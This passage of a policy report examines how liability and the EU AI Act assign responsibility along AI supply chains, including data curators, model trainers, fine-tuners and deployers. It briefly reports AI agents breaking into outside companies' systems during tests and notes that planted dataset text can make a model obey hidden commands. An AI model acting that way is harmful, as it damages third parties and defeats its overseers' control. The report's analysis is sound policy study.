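Companies in the chain can agree in advance not to seek recourse from a small software maker. This covers firms that had fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets when they released the software, counting any companies that own or control them. Suppose a twelve-person company wrote the part of the chatbot that calculates doses, and a bug in it caused a €200,000 injury. Even if the other companies had agreed not to seek recourse from the small company, the customer could still claim the €200,000 from it.

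The European Union justifies the waiver as a way to support innovation and points out that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable in any case. The waiver gives the small company less reason to look for bugs and the chain more reason to test what it buys. This arrangement is sensible if the chain can test the software at reasonable cost. A buyer can easily test a dosing calculator against a pharmacist's tables, but would find it much harder to check what data went into a model.

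### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal files. It doesn't compensate companies, and it excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. According to the European Union, lost money, privacy violations and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability" under it.

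So the patient whose medical letter three firms failed to catch would probably have no claim under the directive, unless the leak made the patient ill. EU data protection law gives a separate right to compensation from those who process personal data, but not from manufacturers as such. The abuse images in LAION's dataset and the résumés in CommonPool also mainly harm privacy and dignity, so the directive covers few of the harms that curators could screen for.

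Another gap in compensation is money lost through an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes. Without proof of fault, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for physical injuries but not for customers' financial losses.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

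All 27 member states must pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, and at least five had done so by the start of that month. The law firm Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in late summer, when the Netherlands was close to adoption. The *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), by the law firm Wolf Theiss, adds Slovakia. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

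In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only draft laws to implement the directive. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so the old national rules will continue for a while in countries that miss the deadline. Bulgaria's draft would apply the new rules retroactively to products released after 8 December.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of the gaps by helping people who sue for negligence. Courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Because the directive covered any harm that national law compensates, it could have helped victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

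*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

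The product liability directive already treats software much like a phone charger if it injures someone or damages their home, so the charger is not the best example. Van Sparrentak's request that a new law cover testing and development does address a gap. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The victims were businesses, which the directive doesn't compensate, and a model under test may not yet be on the market.

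In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says that several members of parliament have raised this problem. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough. But companies fined under the Act pay public authorities, not the people they hurt.

### Discrimination by hiring software

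The main American test of an AI supplier's liability is a discrimination case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US job discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the one hiring, but the law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims that the software disadvantaged protected groups. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had disclosed that it processed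 about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

Chang (2026) examines the weak point of this theory in *Algorithm as Agent*. An agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. A contract that calls the supplier an independent contractor doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

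Chang bases a supplier's liability on its influence over the hiring decision. A company that scores applicants takes part in the hiring, but one that provides only a searchable database does not. The developer of the general-purpose model behind the scoring tool would probably not be liable, because no employer delegated any hiring to it. The theory covers the firm that designed the screening, but none of the parties further upstream that could have checked the training data for bias.

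In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear laws. Workday argued in January 2026 that this undermined the age claim, because an earlier ruling that let job applicants bring such claims had relied on that deference. The judge answered that the ruling had not depended on it. In March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, and Mobley amended his complaint for the third time.

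A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so they are unlikely to bring them, and private claimants have to find their own evidence. Job applicants can't test Workday's software from outside, so the dispute over whether the company can withhold its bias tests as legally privileged matters to them. Companies in Europe may find it harder to keep such tests private because, as Reed Smith notes, many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers. However, the EU's product liability directive won't help a rejected job applicant.

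### Google as a component maker

Megan Garcia brought the best-known American claim against an upstream AI company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on chatbots before starting the company. Google later rehired them and paid to license the company's technology.

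In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. This resembles the distinction in *Winter* between the book and the compass.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google contributed its language model technology and took a substantial part in integrating it into the app, which is the exception to the component-parts doctrine. Google denied having any role in designing or managing the app. The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations, if proven, would be enough to support her claim.

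She never had to, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and similar ones from other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no higher court has decided when a model's maker is liable for an app built with its technology. Google's alleged position also differed from that of companies that train models, sell access to them and leave customers to build their own products.

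Character.AI went bankrupt later in 2026. Anyone with an unpaid claim against it has to share what remains with its other creditors.

### Parties that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that a party with fewer assets than the harm it might cause takes too little care, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. It also has less reason to buy insurance, and it may take on risky work that a richer firm would refuse.

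In the medical letter example, where a leak does harm of 100, a single firm should check twice. The second check costs 10 and cuts the chance of a leak from 20 to 4 percent, so under strict liability the firm does the second check only if a leak would cost it more than 62.5. The next table compares strict liability with a negligence rule that requires two checks.

| Firm's assets | Checks under strict liability | Checks under negligence |
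|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 to 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 to 62.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 62.5 | 2 | 2 |

Shavell found that negligence keeps a somewhat poorer firm careful because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. A firm with assets of 55 pays 20 for two checks, since making only one would bring its expected total to 21, made up of 10 for the check and 11 for a 20 percent chance of losing all its assets. Neither rule gives a firm with almost no assets much reason to be careful.

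Joint and several liability can help by making a richer party cover the shortfall. Suppose a curator with assets of 30 and a wealthy trainer are strictly liable for the letter. If each owes only its own half, the trainer stands to lose 50. A second check would reduce its expected loss by 8, which is less than the check costs, so only one check takes place. If the two are jointly liable, the trainer pays 100 and recovers 30 from the curator, so it stands to lose 70. A second check now reduces its expected loss by 11.2, which is more than the check costs, so the trainer checks twice. The total expected cost falls from 30 to 24, and the patient receives full compensation.

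American law often lacks this safeguard. Many states have limited joint and several liability, and Florida, where Garcia sued, abolished it for most such claims in 2006. If a Florida jury assigned 70 percent of the blame to a bankrupt app company and 30 percent to the company that made its model, the model maker would owe only that share of the damages, and the family would probably never collect most of the rest.

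The argument against joint liability is that it can force a firm to pay for others' mistakes that it could not have prevented. DuPont could do little about Vitek except stop selling to it, and patients lost access to useful implants when suppliers withdrew. A trainer that sells access to its model can ask a customer about its finances and safety tests, or refuse to deal with it, and liability for the customer's unpaid share gives the trainer a reason to do so. A trainer that has published its weights can't vet the people who download them, so under the same liability it could only make the model safer for everyone or stop publishing.

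Sometimes no liable party can pay, for example when a fine-tuner with no money sells an altered version of a model that the open-source exclusion covers. The EU's directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. Wolf Theiss reports that Slovakia has not created one. A fund paid for by the whole industry would help the injured person, but it would encourage screening only if careless firms had to pay more into it.

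## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt, whereas liability law applies afterwards. Public authorities check whether companies comply. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

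So far in this report, "deployer" has meant the company that puts a chatbot or a hiring tool in front of users. In the Act, that company is the *provider* of an AI system, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer.

Most of the Act's requirements for companies that train AI are paperwork. Copyright aside, it requires companies to look for harmful material or behaviour and deal with it in three main cases: the most powerful models, systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that could produce sexual abuse images.

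### Trainers

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 10²³ is typical for a model with a billion weights. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for trainers that put such a model on the market:

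- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' machine-readable reservations;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The documentation must describe how the trainer curated its data, but Article 53 sets no standard for the curation. A trainer that never looked for medical letters complies by accurately describing the filters it ran. The Act's annexes entitle both customers and the authorities to learn where the data came from and how the trainer curated it, but only the authorities can ask what the trainer did to detect unsuitable sources. Trade secrets further limit what customers receive.

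Even so, the duty changes incentives. Once a deployer has read that its supplier didn't filter for personal information, it can't easily claim to have assumed otherwise. A trainer may also choose to run a filter rather than disclose that it has none. The effect is weaker if customers have few suppliers to choose from.

The public summary may do more, because journalists and rivals can read it. The Commission's July 2025 template requires trainers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily, so outsiders can see which models used Common Crawl's pages, as Baack wanted. The template also has a field for measures against illegal content, such as blocklists and classifiers, but a general description is enough. A reader can therefore learn that a trainer used a hash list, but perhaps not which one or when.

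The copyright duty comes closest to a duty to screen, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows how a trainer might pass part of it upstream. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission accepted it in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and not bypass paywalls. A March 2025 draft would also have required them to try to find out whether the crawlers used to collect third-party datasets had obeyed robots.txt. The final code dropped that measure, and its crawling promises cover crawlers that signatories run themselves or that others run on their behalf.

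A trainer that downloads Common Crawl's archive is neither running a crawler nor having one run on its behalf. Article 53 still requires it to have a policy for identifying copyright reservations, whoever collected the pages, but the code of practice doesn't explain how to do this for an old archive. A trainer therefore has clearer duties if it crawls the web itself than if it uses someone else's crawl.

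### Free models

Trainers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, don't have to prepare either set of documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission explains in its answers to questions about its July 2025 guidelines that open models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. It also says that a model doesn't qualify if the trainer monetises it. Llama's restrictions on use would probably disqualify it too.

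The transparency argument is good for the model but weak for its training data. Anyone can test published weights, but nobody can tell from them which pages the trainer removed from the data. A deployer that builds on a free model therefore has a right to the least information, even though it may have to compensate an injured person on its own under the EU's Product Liability Directive. It can reduce this risk by choosing a model whose publisher documents the data anyway, as Ai2 does.

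### The most powerful models

Stricter rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their reach or capabilities could harm the public across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The trainer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, but may argue that the model is no more capable than ordinary ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which reduces the incentive to train models just under it.

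Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these providers' main duties, which include testing the model against deliberate attacks, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft. The duties also apply to providers of free models.

The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signatories must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that limit and report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and blocking some requests.

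These duties require trainers to screen, and a trainer can't meet them by telling deployers to be careful. Of all the Act's duties, they also best fit what the responsible party can do, because dangerous knowledge is easiest to remove before training. But the four risks have little to do with a stranger's résumé or medical letter, and a trainer could fully meet the commitments on biological weapons while its model reproduced these documents.

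The code also deals with buck-passing inside a company. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks that this is happening. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, focuses on this division of roles because it needs the most clarification. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought that ethical questions belonged to somebody earlier or later in the chain. At a company that signed the code, they could at least identify who is responsible for systemic risk.

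Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

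### Crawlers and curators

The Act gives crawlers and curators no general duty of their own because it regulates systems and models, and a dataset is neither. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of the key parties, from model providers through fine-tuners and integrators to deployers. The taxonomy does not include whoever gathered the data. If LAION released its 2022 dataset today, the Act would not require it to check the images against a hash list.

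A dataset curator that also trains a model, like Ai2, has a trainer's duties for that model. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists a ban on untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. Common Crawl and LAION collect pictures or links to them, including many of faces, but the ban doesn't apply because they don't collect them to build a tool that recognises people.

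A third exception, which could matter more, takes effect in December 2027. Companies that supply components or services for a high-risk system must then agree in writing to help its provider comply, and a company that sells training data for a medical tool may well count as a supplier. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. LAION might be exempt because its licence is open, although that licence covers links rather than software. Common Crawl's terms of use are not an open-source licence, so whether it is exempt is less clear.

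All other pressure on crawlers and curators must come through their customers. A trainer that must publicly name its datasets may choose better ones. The maker of a high-risk system must use training data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, so it has a reason to pay a curator for careful work. No comparable standard applies to the general-purpose models that use most of the free data.

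### Fine-tuners and the one-third test

The Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change a model before becoming responsible for it. *Recital 109*, in the preamble, says only that a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* reported an early reading that anyone who altered a general-purpose model would have duties in proportion to the change.

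The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are much more lenient. A company that changes another's model (a *downstream modifier*) becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and the test is whether it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Take a model with 70 billion weights and an original training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The modifier becomes a provider above

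10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An ordinary fine-tune might use 100 million tokens of a company's own documents and go through them three times. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about 1/26,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens, which is the scale of building a new model. Even Ai2's further training of its larger Olmo 3 model, which took about a fifth as long as the original run, would probably have stayed below the threshold if another company had done it.

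Trainers often keep their computing figures secret, so the guidelines give substitutes for modifiers that neither know the figure nor can estimate it.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in FLOP | The fine-tune above is smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 26,000 |
| Figure unknown, original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 26,000 |
| Figure unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 260 |

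The rule in the last row oddly penalizes the modifier when the trainer keeps its compute secret. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the line for systemic risk. A modifier that knows this has a threshold of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one that can't find out has a threshold fifty times lower. The rule therefore gives the modifier a reason to ask, unlike the liability rules that reward ignorance.

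A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. The Commission says both limits support innovation by letting most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier draft that set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary models. The institute knew of no publicly available model whose modification had reached that level. For a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the final threshold is about a hundred times higher.

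A weak point in the Commission's reasoning is that a low threshold would burden nobody much if modifiers only have to describe the change and its data. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the duties manageable and notes that companies usually need the same paperwork for other reasons. However, many modifiers are individuals, and a rule covering all the hundreds of thousands of altered models on Hugging Face would be impossible to enforce.

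The more serious objection is that computing, though a fair proxy for how much a model has learned, is a poor one for whether it still refuses dangerous requests, since a short fine-tune can weaken safety training. The test also applies to each modifier separately. If five companies in a row each add a fifth of the original computing, together they have used as much as the original training did, but none of them has to document anything. A fine-tuner below the threshold therefore has no reason under these rules to test how it changed the safeguards, and any reason has to come from the product it builds, its customers or a contract.

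The Act doesn't require a company that modifies a model to tell the original trainer anything, although the trainer of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing that risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), advice from the law firm Orrick, therefore suggests that trainers use contracts to make licensees report their modifications, supply documentation and accept audits. This could work between two companies that negotiate, but a trainer that publishes its weights doesn't know who to audit.

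### Who answers for a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules for products cover high-risk systems, which include tools for sorting job applications and scoring loan applicants, and some medical devices. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy, keep records and report serious incidents. Article 25 determines which party in the supply chain has these duties.

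Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a staffing agency that buys a general office chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, and the chatbot company stops being the provider of that system.

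This gives the duty to the party that knows how the system is used, which makes sense for the reasons Brown gave. But the agency can't tell why the chatbot ranks one applicant above another without help from the company that made it. The Act therefore requires the earlier provider to cooperate. Under the July 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

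The earlier provider has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one, which takes only a sentence. For example, if a chatbot company's terms prohibit customers from using the product for hiring, it owes the agency nothing under this rule. A disclaimer in a private contract only moves money between the firms that signed it, but this one removes a duty that the law would otherwise impose.

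There is a decent case for letting a company avoid the duty to supply safety files by banning high-risk uses of its product. A company that sells a writing aid to a million customers can't prepare files for every use they might invent, and a clear ban lets a staffing agency know to look for a supplier that permits use in hiring. But if every large chatbot company routinely includes the ban, the agency has no such supplier to turn to, and some agencies will use the chatbot for hiring anyway. The clause doesn't require the company to enforce its ban or to stop selling to a staffing agency whose purpose is obvious.

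In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm could lead the upstream firm to do less on safety. Article 25, with its exit for upstream firms, comes close to this arrangement, at least for model trainers below the systemic-risk threshold, though the rules for high-risk systems may be strict enough to prevent that result.

### Written agreements with suppliers

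The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of supplied items and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported the provisional deal on both changes during the negotiations.

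*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why this will be hard to apply. Suppose the staffing agency buys an AI agent that combines several companies' models and uses a web search service. The agency may not know who made the models, and the search company doesn't know that its results are helping to rank applicants, so they can't sign agreements with all the parties involved.

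Schnurr recommends that information pass through existing contracts. The agency would deal with the company that sold it the agent, and that company would get what it needed from the model makers. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under the Act. He warns that otherwise rules meant for high-risk uses would spread to ordinary digital services, and that suppliers facing vague or excessive demands might refuse to serve fields such as medicine, as DuPont did when it withdrew from implant materials.

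The proposal is practical, but it would leave links beyond the first contract to private bargaining, where small firms have little power. The Act barely addresses those earlier links, as Schnurr acknowledges. His paper appeared in a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, both of which could be suppliers under this rule. He alone is responsible for the conclusions, and his proposal does not always favor suppliers.

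The paragraph on written agreements has no exit like the one for earlier providers. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, but he thinks this shouldn't help a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted that use, for instance because it had marketed its product for it. If the Commission adopted the same condition for the chatbot company, only companies that really keep out of high-risk work could use the exit.

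Schnurr also lists what data suppliers could disclose, including the data's general content, the quality checks they ran, known gaps and the results of bias tests. He suggests that a regulator or trusted third party could check secrets, such as where the data came from, and confirm the result to the customer. This would ease the conflict between a curator's trade secrets and a deployer's need to know. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would change whom the supplier owes its duty to, so he thinks it would need Commission guidance.

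Publishers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare documentation for customers under Article 53, but the open-source exemption from written agreements expressly excludes general-purpose models. A non-profit that publishes its model's weights may therefore owe a written agreement to every hospital supplier that downloads them. Perhaps a licence could serve as the agreement, though a licence with no commitment to help would hardly enable the supplier to comply.

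### Keeping a model out of the EU

A trainer can also try to avoid the Act altogether. Suppose an American company gives its model to a Canadian app maker, which sells an app containing the model in France. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the American company has put the model on the EU market and is the model's provider. But if the American company has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the use of its model in products meant for the EU, the app maker becomes the model's provider.

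The app maker would then have to produce a summary of training data it never saw and a copyright policy for a model it didn't train. Its sensible choice is to use another model or stay out of France. The rule ensures that someone within reach of the EU's authorities is always responsible, but that party can't carry out the duty. The American company loses the fees of customers who sell in Europe, unless it gives its model away.

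A partial exclusion, such as the one in Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4, probably doesn't keep a model off the EU market in the sense the guidelines require. The licence withheld the rights to Llama 4's image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, but the restriction did not apply to end users of products containing them. An American firm could therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in Europe with Meta's permission.

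### A duty to prevent abuse images

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, also created the Act's most direct duty to prevent a particular harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to put on the market an AI system meant to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

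The preamble lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and ways to detect and report abuse. A provider can choose among them, so it could rely on output filters even if abuse images remained in the training data. But the standard is whether the result was reasonably foreseeable, so failing to test does not excuse a company. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

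The duty falls on whoever puts the system on the market, regardless of what the upstream parties did. A company that builds an image app on somebody else's model has to check that model or add its own filters. An organisation that only uses the app breaks the law only if it uses it in order to make prohibited images, so it has no reason under this rule to check the safeguards.

It is less certain how the ban applies to a company that trains a model and publishes only the weights. The ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. But the preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrections are reasonable, so lawmakers expected the ban to cover some of them. Had the ban existed in 2022, Stability AI could have argued that it didn't apply to the weights of Stable Diffusion, but could hardly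 have argued the same about its own image-generation website.

The preamble says the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate testing for such images, but only where national law provides a defence, so it gives testers in other countries no added protection.

### Dates and enforcement

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for trainers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
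| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that produce abuse images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council deferred them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would apply them. The duties on trainers did not change, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. So for at least sixteen months, trainers have to describe their models to deployers, while most deployers of hiring tools have no duty under the Act to act on that information.

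The deferral also gives companies a reason to release systems early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and if even one unit was sold before then, later units of the same type are exempt too. A company can release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. It then has a reason to postpone any improvement large enough to count as a significant change, including safety improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

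The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and it had announced no fines under them by early December 2026. In the incidents that have attracted the most attention, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Those incidents concern how developers control their own models, not whether a supplier withheld information from a customer or a deployer ignored a warning.

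The Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office if the trainer breaks its duties, for example by refusing to hand over documentation. Such a complaint could lead to a case, but few small firms will want to report a supplier they can't replace. Disputes over written agreements or the duty to cooperate can't lead to fines before December 2027.

If one company, or one group of companies, makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office generally supervises both. If different companies make them, supervision is split. For example, if a German start-up builds a hiring tool on an American company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. If the German authority finds a fault in the tool, it may then have to establish whether the model caused it, using documents that only the AI Office can demand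 from the company that trained the model.

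## Rules that would give someone a reason to screen

The AI Act mostly requires companies to describe their screening, and liability law often doesn't make the party that could have screened liable. Lawmakers have tried several remedies for similar problems in nuclear power, software and mortgage lending, where a firm early in the chain can leave a later one with the damage.

### Making one party pay for everything

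After a nuclear accident, victims can normally claim only from the company that operates the plant, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives two reasons for it in *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. Channelling avoids long disputes about which firm was to blame, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident, so insurers can put all their cover behind the operator. The operator pays whether or not it was careless, but countries may cap the amount and set a time limit for claims.

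Courts have applied the rule strictly. After the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima, about 3,800 people from Japan and 32 other countries sued the reactor makers Toshiba, Hitachi and GE. A Japanese court rejected the suit in 2016, according to Business Standard's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable*. Morgan Lewis' *Lessons from the Ninth Circuit's Recent Fukushima Ruling* (2020) describes a separate American suit that GE won because Japanese law let victims claim only from the operator, TEPCO. Japan doesn't cap an operator's liability, but TEPCO could not have paid the victims without government money.

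If the law made the trainer alone liable for the medical letter, the trainer would check, because a check costs 10 and prevents harm of 80. A second check by the curator would cost the curator 10 and save the trainer another 16, so the trainer could pay the curator 13 to do it. The total cost would be 24, the lowest possible. This works only if the trainer can deal with the curator and confirm that it did the work. If the trainer just downloads a free dataset, only the trainer checks and the total is 30. Splitting the loss three ways and having one firm screen also costs 30, but when the trainer alone is liable, everyone knows which firm will screen.

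A cap on the trainer's liability can undo part of this. The curator's check saves the trainer 16 percent of what it would owe for a leak, so the trainer will pay for the check only if the cap is above 62.5.

India tried a different rule in a 2010 law, which let an operator that had paid victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. The rule is attractive in principle because the careless party pays, but foreign reactor makers were reluctant to enter the market. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* names their open-ended exposure as a key reason. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, an insurance pool set up in 2015 failed to reassure them, largely because of its cost and the risk that remained.

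India replaced the law in December 2025 (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). Operators can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or somebody caused the accident deliberately. The new law caps an operator's liability at between about $12 million and $360 million, depending on the size of the plant. CSIS warns that this may be too little after a catastrophe and suggests a dedicated fund to cover the rest.

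Critics of channelling say that suppliers nobody can sue may do poor work. But according to a Harvard study described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context*, operators will choose only suppliers with the best reputation for safety. This assumes that buyers can judge their suppliers. A power company can send engineers to inspect a reactor part, and a large model trainer could audit a data curator. A pharmacy chain renting a model has much less information for judging its supplier.

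*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced AI models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Trout argues that a cap gives up little because a company can never pay more than it owns. He would therefore set the cap well above what a developer could pay and require insurance to cover it. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it might make them do less.

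A nuclear plant has one operator, but thousands of people may run and alter a model with public weights. If the trainer had to pay for any harm those people caused, it would probably stop publishing weights, and outside researchers and small firms would lose access to them. Exclusive liability would also protect fine-tuners from claims even when they had removed the safeguards. The proposal covers only catastrophes, so it would not help the patient whose letter leaked.

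### Making the seller check its parts

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty to screen on the firm that sells the finished product. It covers most products that contain software or connect to a network, including AI systems (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must take due care that parts made by others, including free software written by volunteers, don't weaken the product's security. A manufacturer might check whether a part still gets security updates, search public lists of known flaws or test the part itself. If it finds a flaw, it must tell whoever maintains the part and share any fix it has written.

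A duty to report faults to suppliers would be useful for datasets because it would give firms a reason to track where their material came from. Amazon found suspected abuse images in its training data but couldn't say where they came from, so nobody upstream could remove them.

In the medical letter example, the deployer would have to make sure that its product was safe. If it ran one check itself, the total cost would be 30. If it also got proof that the trainer had run one, the total would be 24 plus the cost of the proof, so asking for proof is worthwhile only if it costs less than 6. A standard certificate might cost that little, but a separate questionnaire from each customer probably wouldn't.

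Only part of the Act applies so far. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Until the rest of the Act applies, a manufacturer that doesn't look for such attacks has less to report. From December 2027 it will also have to test its products regularly, which will make it harder for the manufacturer to plead ignorance.

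The Act deals only with security. Text that an attacker planted in a dataset to make a model obey hidden commands might count as a flaw in the product, but a stranger's medical letter in the same dataset probably wouldn't. A similar duty for privacy or illegal images would need a new law.

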